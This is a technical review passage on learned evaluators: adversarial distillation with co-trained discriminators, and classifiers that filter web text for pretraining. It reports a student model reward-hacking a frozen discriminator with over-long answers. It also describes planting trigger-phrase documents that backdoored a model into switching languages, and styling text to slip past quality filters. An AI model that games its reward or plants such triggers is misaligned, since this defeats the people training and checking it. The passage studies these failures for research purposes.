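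The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a score. For each prompt, it learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as ordinary reward models. The student then trains by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as its reward. Both networks update at every step. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered about 200,000 prompts from real conversations. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

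To test whether updating the discriminator mattered, Chi and colleagues also tried a frozen one. They fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers for one epoch, then froze it and trained a discriminator on its outputs for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps the student was hacking the reward, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's, which averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With the co-trained discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps and they saw no sign of reward hacking.

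A plausible explanation is that the frozen discriminator had learned to give higher scores to longer or more detailed answers, and its training data contained no examples of answers that were too long. Co-training corrects this error much as relabelling does for a reward model.

The claim of "no sign of reward hacking" may be slightly generous. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after it, which moved them further from the teacher's length. Chi and colleagues also selected the checkpoint to report for each run by its GPT-4o score, considering only checkpoints whose answers had an acceptable length. A co-trained discriminator evidently prevents runaway growth in answer length, but it may not prevent smaller increases.

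GPT-4o's ratings of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 48.7 to 49.2 with fine-tuning alone and to 50.8 with GAD. A score of 50 means parity with GPT-4o's own answers. In nearly all of Chi and colleagues' human-judged comparisons, GAD's answers won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

Keeping the two networks evenly matched mattered, as it does with images. Without initial training for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning alone. Without initial training for the student, it scored 49.7, probably because the discriminator could then tell the two sets of answers apart too easily. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were more robust, but their reward models were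 frozen, so size was one of the few protections available.

Language models are less exposed to vanishing gradients than image generators, because the model being trained (the student) does not learn from the gradient of the discriminator's score. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of −9, −8 and −7 therefore have practically the same effect as −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. A discriminator that easily recognises every answer as the student's can still be useful if it ranks those answers sensibly.

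The discriminator's labels record whether the teacher or the student wrote an answer, not whether the answer is good. If the teacher's answers contain confident falsehoods, a perfect discriminator will reward the student for producing them too.

### Stored answers for a moving discriminator

A co-trained discriminator can still forget. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) applied an old remedy, a buffer of past examples, to GAD. They stored the latest 4,096 comparisons between teacher and student answers and drew half of each discriminator batch from them. The batch size stayed the same, so the discriminator did no extra training. The student still learned only from its current answers, and the stored ones affected it only through the reward.

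The table gives ratings from three language models, averaged over four sets of prompts. As before, a rating of 50 means parity with the reference answers, and ratings from different judges can't be compared.

| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning alone | GAD | GAD with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
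| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Stored answers raised the rating by 1 to 2 points in every row, and on each set of prompts separately. Ma and colleagues caution that these comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The gains are small, but about as large as GAD's advantage over fine-tuning. For the Qwen student, that advantage nearly disappeared under one judge, which makes GAD look less impressive than it did in the original experiments.

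Ma and colleagues also tracked the discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the student. In one run of 748 updates per method, accuracy averaged about 90% both with and without stored answers. It fell below 50% six times without stored answers, with a low of 41%, and once with them, to 46%. When accuracy is below 50%, the reward favours the student's own habits over the teacher's. But each discriminator judged a different student, so the difference could reflect a steadier discriminator or a student that happened to be easier to recognise.

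The buffer holds only the last 16 steps, so it contains no examples of a fault that disappeared 100 steps earlier. Preventing forgetting may therefore not be its main benefit. It could also help by averaging out the peculiarities of individual batches. Ma and colleagues prove that stored answers make the reward more accurate if they reduce its random error by more than the bias they introduce, but the experiments measure neither. Trying a longer buffer would test the two explanations, since it should help more if forgetting is the problem and less if old answers mainly add bias.

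*SODA* (2026) disputes that co-training is worthwhile. It describes GAD as severely unstable and prohibitively demanding of memory, and proposes a less resource-intensive alternative without a discriminator. The memory complaint is plausible, because GAD has to train a second network as large as the student. The instability complaint contradicts Chi and colleagues' report of stable training over thousands of steps. Ma and colleagues' measurements fall between the two accounts, since the discriminator they measured was usually right but had brief lapses.

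## Classifiers that filter web text for pretraining

Quality filters show how a learned evaluator can fail when no model is trained to raise its scores. Unlike a generator's output, a web page does not change in response to the scores it receives. These filters matter because language models train mostly on web text during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next word. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) notes that two popular datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, were built by using classifiers to remove around 90% of the data.

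### From a few good pages to a filtered crawl

Engineers usually train the classifier to distinguish good examples, such as encyclopedia articles, from a random sample of the crawl. They then use it to score every page from 0 to 1 and keep those that pass a cut-off, such as the top 10%.

The classifier must use little compute per page because it runs on billions of pages. Many filters use fastText, which takes only words and short word sequences as input. FineWeb-Edu's filter was trained on ratings instead of examples of good pages. A large language model, Llama 3 70B, rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a model with 110 million parameters learned to reproduce the ratings. The filter keeps pages that score at least 3.

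*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that no set of good examples is likely to cover all high-quality text. If the good examples include no medical abstracts, the only such abstracts in the classifier's training data come from the crawl sample, where they are labelled "bad". Keeping only the top-scoring fraction k of a crawl also shifts its distribution by log(1/k) nats, or 2.3 nats for the top 10%.

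There is a further difficulty that even a perfect classifier would have. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, point out that the best possible classifier gives a page the score

share among good examples / (share among good examples + share of the crawl)

This is the formula for the optimal discriminator, with the crawl in place of the generator's output. A page scores highly if it is common among the good examples relative to the crawl, so a high-scoring page may be neither good nor typical of the good examples. The table shows this with invented numbers.

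| Kind of page | Share of good examples | Share of crawl | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with answers | 30% | 2% | 0.94 |
| Explanations | 50% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Stories | 20% | 8% | 0.71 |
| Advertising | 0% | 80% | 0 |

Keeping the top 20% removes all the advertising and leaves 10% questions, 50% explanations and 40% stories, which is fairly close to the good examples. The KL divergence of the good examples from the training data falls from 1.8 nats to 0.2. Keeping the top 12% removes every story, and keeping the top 2% leaves only questions with answers. Stricter filtering first brings the data closer to the good examples and then moves it further away, even though the classifier has made no errors.

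### Six strengths of the same filter

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested the conventional view at the time that stricter filtering always gave better training data. The test imitated the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which discarded about 98.7% of the crawled text. It used a fastText classifier, with examples of good text taken from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

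Like OpenAI, Gao used a random threshold instead of a fixed one. For each page, the program draws a number τ from a Pareto distribution, and keeps the page if τ is greater than 1 − score. With the version of that distribution that starts at zero, the chance of keeping a page is

(2 − score)^(−α)

where α sets the strength of the filter. A page with a score of 1 always survives. A page with a score of 0 survives 50% of the time at α = 1 and 0.4% of the time at α = 8.

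Gao used six filter strengths, which discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. Stricter filters normally leave less text, so Gao processed enough of the crawl at each strength to yield 40 GB. Gao then trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on each 40 GB set and tested it on 13 tasks, including common-sense, reading comprehension and biomedical questions.

Average accuracy first rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tests gave results near chance or too noisy to interpret, but most of the others showed the same rise and fall. The best filter strength varied between tests, and the strictest filter was almost never the best. The error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

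The strictest filter in this experiment moved the data at most 2.7 nats from the crawl, about as far as best-of-40 moves a policy. Selection with a reward model can often go much further than that before results decline. A decline after so little selection suggests that the score was a poor measure of what the tests required across a large part of the crawl, not just on a few unusual pages.

### Noise, or the wrong kind of page?

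Gao suspected that the filter was discarding good text that did not resemble OpenWebText2, and trained a second fastText classifier to tell books from OpenWebText pages and measure how book-like each filtered dataset was. The share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, then fell sharply. A filter that favoured quality in general should have raised that share, because spam looks nothing like a book. Text resembling abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, followed a similar pattern but began to fall earlier.

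The losses roughly matched the test results. Accuracy at predicting the last word of passages from novels began to fall only after the filter had discarded about another 20% of the crawl. The main drop in accuracy on biomedical questions came slightly after the drop in PubMed-like text.

Gao nevertheless speculates that regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise, caused the decline. A mismatch of domains fits the evidence better, because ordinary noise would shrink the gains from stricter filtering but would not normally make average quality fall. The score measured resemblance to pages linked from Reddit, which distinguishes articles from spam but also ranks news and discussion above equally readable novels and medical abstracts. The score tracked quality over most of its range but not at the top, which is closer to extremal Goodhart.

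Unlike the value of a single output, the value of a page in a dataset depends on the other pages kept, and neither label quite covers this. The millionth news article may teach a model less than the first thousand novels would, even if it is better written. A filter that measured the quality of each page perfectly could still produce a dataset that is too narrow.

The classifier in the book test was trained to distinguish books from OpenWebText, so spam, which resembles neither, falls outside its training data. If it classified some spam as book-like, removing that spam would lower the measured share of books. A more direct test would have been to put book-like text back into a filtered dataset and see whether the scores recovered, but Gao did not do this.

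A low classifier score for a domain's text does not always mean that filtering will hurt performance in that domain. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filtering improved results on nearly all tasks. Its classifier ranked academic and biomedical text among the lowest in quality, yet questions in those domains benefited most. The amount of filtering may explain the difference from Gao's biomedical results, which fell suddenly when filtering was strong, but the two experiments also used different data and models.

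### Better results without closer imitation

Engineers often justify filtering as a substitute for good examples when they have too few. Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple tested whether filtered text resembles the good examples. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, using several sets of good examples in turn. These included answers written by GPT models (OpenOrca), scientific text (KnowledgePile), mathematical web pages and questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered text, always with enough of it to avoid repetition.

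Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filters became stricter. The exception was the filter based on mathematical pages, whose strictest setting did worse, probably because it selected pages that were too specialised.

The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the good examples themselves. For a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly, the average loss on the good examples is

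entropy of the good examples + KL(good examples ‖ filtered data)

The entropy does not depend on the filter, so a higher loss means the filtered data are further from the good examples. For every set except ARC-Easy, the loss fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl, even though those filters improved ARC-Easy accuracy.

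To find out where the loss came from, Nait Saada and colleagues ranked the KnowledgePile documents by the classifier's score and split them into ten equal groups. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top group and sharply raised it on the bottom one. In the invented example, the stories would fall in the bottom group, because they are common enough on the web to score lower. The filter in effect selects among the good examples as well as among web pages.

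This selection can be useful. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy results, while the same amount of training on the whole set did not. CRISP, an alternative to filtering, sorts the crawl into clusters and samples from them in the proportions found among the good examples. With OpenOrca as the good examples, CRISP gave a lower loss on those examples than filtering did, but worse test results. With ARC-Easy as the good examples, CRISP also gave better test results, because doing well on the test then meant imitating those examples.

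Nait Saada and colleagues also compared filtering with training on an ample supply of "good" text. They took the top 20% of the crawl according to an OpenOrca filter and used it as a new set of good examples. A model trained directly on this set reached an accuracy of 50.1%, while a model trained on the top 1% of the crawl, chosen by a second filter based on that set, reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtering can beat training on high-quality data. But their high-quality set was itself a loosely filtered crawl, so the result may show only that adding a second, stricter round of filtering beats one mild round. It is little evidence of how filtering compares with training on a large supply of carefully edited books.

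They also propose a stricter definition of quality. Under this definition, a model trained on the cleaner of two datasets should do at least as well on the dirtier one as a model trained on the dirtier one, because clean data are easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when the classifier defined the levels of quality. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those top pages, perhaps because middling pages are more varied.

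They advise using filters to remove bad text on a large scale, not to find a tiny set of excellent pages. This agrees with Gao's finding that scores rose and then fell as filtering got stronger, but their ARC-Easy results kept improving at strengths where most of Gao's tests had peaked. One likely reason is that ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, which resemble the explanations that these filters favour, whereas Gao's 13 tests included passages from novels. The two studies also used different classifiers and different examples of good text.

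### Educational, or written like an encyclopedia?

A classifier can also give higher scores for a feature that merely accompanies good text. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca filter favoured shorter documents, because OpenOrca's documents were shorter than typical web pages. Changing the lengths of the good examples did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when they also chose shorter pages for the crawl sample, so that length no longer helped to distinguish the good examples from the crawl sample.

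*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how style affects filter scores. A language model rewrote each of 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the dataset from which FineWeb-Edu was filtered, in the style of Wikipedia. It was instructed to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. Three filters then scored both versions of each page. Two of them, called NemoCurator, came from Nemotron-CC and were trained on ratings by the language models Mixtral and Nemotron.

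| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected pages that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a cut-off of 3 and comes from the body of the paper. The abstract attributes the 7% figure to FineWeb-Edu instead, but the body is probably right, since it lists the three filters separately. Su and colleagues found that only about 7% of the text in a crawl sample scored at least 3 on FineWeb-Edu's scale, so even 6% would be a large change.

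Rewriting raised the scores of some pages by much more than the average. A review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips rose from 0.52 to 2.76, close to the cut-off. A teaching resource on binary code, which already scored 4.17, barely changed. In a separate sample covering 26 subject areas, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in every area.

Rewriting a page is meant to change its style but not its facts, so a rise in score looks like causal Goodhart. Part of the rise may be legitimate, though, because the criteria for the original ratings include coherence and a clear, consistent style, so a tidier page deserves some credit. The language model may also have slightly changed the content.

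Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced some of the problem to the ratings that the filter learned from. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the same instructions as the language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. The result still shows that a filter that matched the language model's ratings more closely would overrate some text.

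They did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so the effect of letting them through is unknown. Su and colleagues rewrote low-scoring pages in Wikipedia style to remove noise and errors, and report that this improved test results, so a dull page may be harmless once its prose is improved.

Deliberate abuse is more worrying. Someone who wants a model to learn particular text could write it in an encyclopedic style to pass the filter, and it would then no longer be true that nobody optimises web text against the filter. A small amount of such text might be enough. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English language models, reports a test with 25,600 documents planted directly in the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by a switch from English to French. The 8-billion-parameter model saw each document once and afterwards switched languages in 98.9%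 of tests with the trigger.

### Random thresholds and several classifiers

A random threshold keeps a few low-scoring pages, so a kind of writing that the classifier scores low becomes rare but does not disappear. In the invented example, some stories would remain however strong the filtering. Gao used random thresholds throughout and still saw accuracy fall, so they do not prevent the decline. The experiment included no fixed cut-offs for comparison, so it is unclear whether random thresholds delay it.

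*Olmo 3* (2025) repeats higher-scoring pages more often in its training data, up to seven times, instead of applying a single cut-off. Each of 24 topics has its own repetition schedule, so a page about fashion is compared with other pages about fashion rather than with physics lessons.

Su and colleagues combined three classifiers, the two from NemoCurator and DCLM's. They converted each classifier's scores to ranks from 0 to 19, with 5% of pages at each rank, and gave every page the highest of its three ranks. Cautious ensembles of reward models use the lowest score instead. The difference makes sense because training pushes a policy towards overrated answers, whereas the main fault of existing filters was that they missed good pages. Su and colleagues estimated that FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's filters each found only about 10% of the high-quality text.

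Pages with a rank of 19, the highest, made up 12.6% of the text. That rank would hold 5% of documents if the three classifiers always agreed and 15% if they never did. The classifiers therefore seem to disagree a good deal about which pages are best, although the comparison is rough because the 12.6% is a share of text and the other two figures are shares of documents.

Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, varying only the web portion. The model trained on their best data scored 59.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, compared with 53.4 for the model trained on DCLM's data. Nearly half of their best data was text rewritten by a language model, so the gain does not isolate the effect of combining classifiers. Training on their full dataset gave a score of 53.0, about the same as DCLM's, but that dataset has four times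 as much distinct real text, which is useful for long training runs because repeating the same pages eventually stops helping.

Taking the highest rank also lets a page through if any one classifier overrates it. Two of the three classifiers are the ones whose scores Wikipedia style raised most in the rewriting test. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) makes the related criticism that combining correlated scores biases the total and makes the selected data less varied.

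### Balancing subjects and formats

Engineers can keep a filter from discarding whole domains by setting each domain's share of the data in advance and using the classifier only to choose pages within each domain. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a crawl of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorial or news article.

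To find good proportions, they trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture. They aimed for good results on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the sensible continuation of an everyday description. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens chosen in various ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the average covers nine tests.

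| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Balanced domains, no filter | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, balanced domains | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| DCLM filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| DCLM filter, balanced domains | 33.8 | 63.1 | 56.1 |

A model trained on pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's filter did worse on HellaSwag than one trained on random pages, but balancing the domains turned this loss into a gain of 5 points. Gao's study did not test whether restoring neglected kinds of text repairs the damage, and this result comes close to such a test. The repair is less surprising because HellaSwag was one of the two tests that Wettig and colleagues tuned the mixture for. On the seven tests they did not tune for, balancing still added an average of 1.6 points for FineWeb-Edu's filter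 and 0.7 for DCLM's.

Wettig and colleagues also copied the proportions of topics and formats that each filter produces, but picked pages at random within each domain. This recovered 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter and 35% of the gain from DCLM's. Most of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter on these tests therefore comes from changing the mix of topics and formats rather than from choosing better pages on the same topic. DCLM's filter seems to depend more on differences between individual pages.

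The best mixture depends on the target. The MMLU mixture favoured science and academic writing, while the HellaSwag mixture favoured hobbies, fashion and tutorials. Whoever balances the data therefore has to choose which topics to favour, whereas the filter favours some by accident. Wettig and colleagues caution that their predicted proportions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

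### Judging a filter by the model it produces

Training a model on the text a filter keeps and then testing that model gives a gold score for the whole dataset. This score reflects the dataset's variety, which scores for single pages cannot measure. Su and colleagues did this for each of their 20 ranks. They continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on new data, 34% of which came from the rank being tested. They merged the ranks into five levels based on average test results. Ranks 12 to 17, which hold 46% of the text, became a single level, which suggests that the classifiers' ranking is a poor guide to usefulness in that range.

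*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the same kind of test for filters in several languages, with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 103 billion tokens from each. The computation required limits how many filters anyone can compare, so the models have to be small. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small models predict which dataset will be best for a larger one. The computation needed for a reliable choice depended heavily on the benchmark, and eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at a single small size.

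This gold score is flawed too, because filters can favour questions from the benchmarks that engineers use to judge them. *Gaperon* describes an experiment that hid 35 questions and their answers, taken from three benchmarks, among 99,965 web pages. DCLM's classifier ranked every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, the school mathematics set, in the top 5%. If such questions had leaked onto the web, keeping the top 5% would make them about 20 times as common in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the benchmark questions highly. A classifier that the Gaperon researchers trained on ratings of general quality did not noticeably favour them.

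The likely cause is the choice of examples of good text. DCLM took its examples from written instructions with answers and a Reddit forum for simple explanations, which have much the same form as test questions. The same researchers found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, a model that used DCLM's filter, compared with 1% for its predecessor. Models tended to score higher on the copied questions, including models from other developers, so those questions may simply be easier.

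Leaked test data does not explain all the benefits of filtering. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched several datasets for text from 12 tests. For nine of the tests, it found matches for under 0.3% of the questions. The other three tests had the most matches in FineWeb-Edu, but these were shared reference passages, not leaked answers.

Engineers can reduce the risk by removing test questions before filtering and by setting aside some tests that are not used to choose the filter. Neither step helps if all the tests favour the same kind of text. The Gaperon models, whose training data was filtered for linguistic quality, scored below many rivals on standard benchmarks. Their developers report that this filtering improved the models' general writing more than their test scores. Multiple-choice questions would not detect that advantage.
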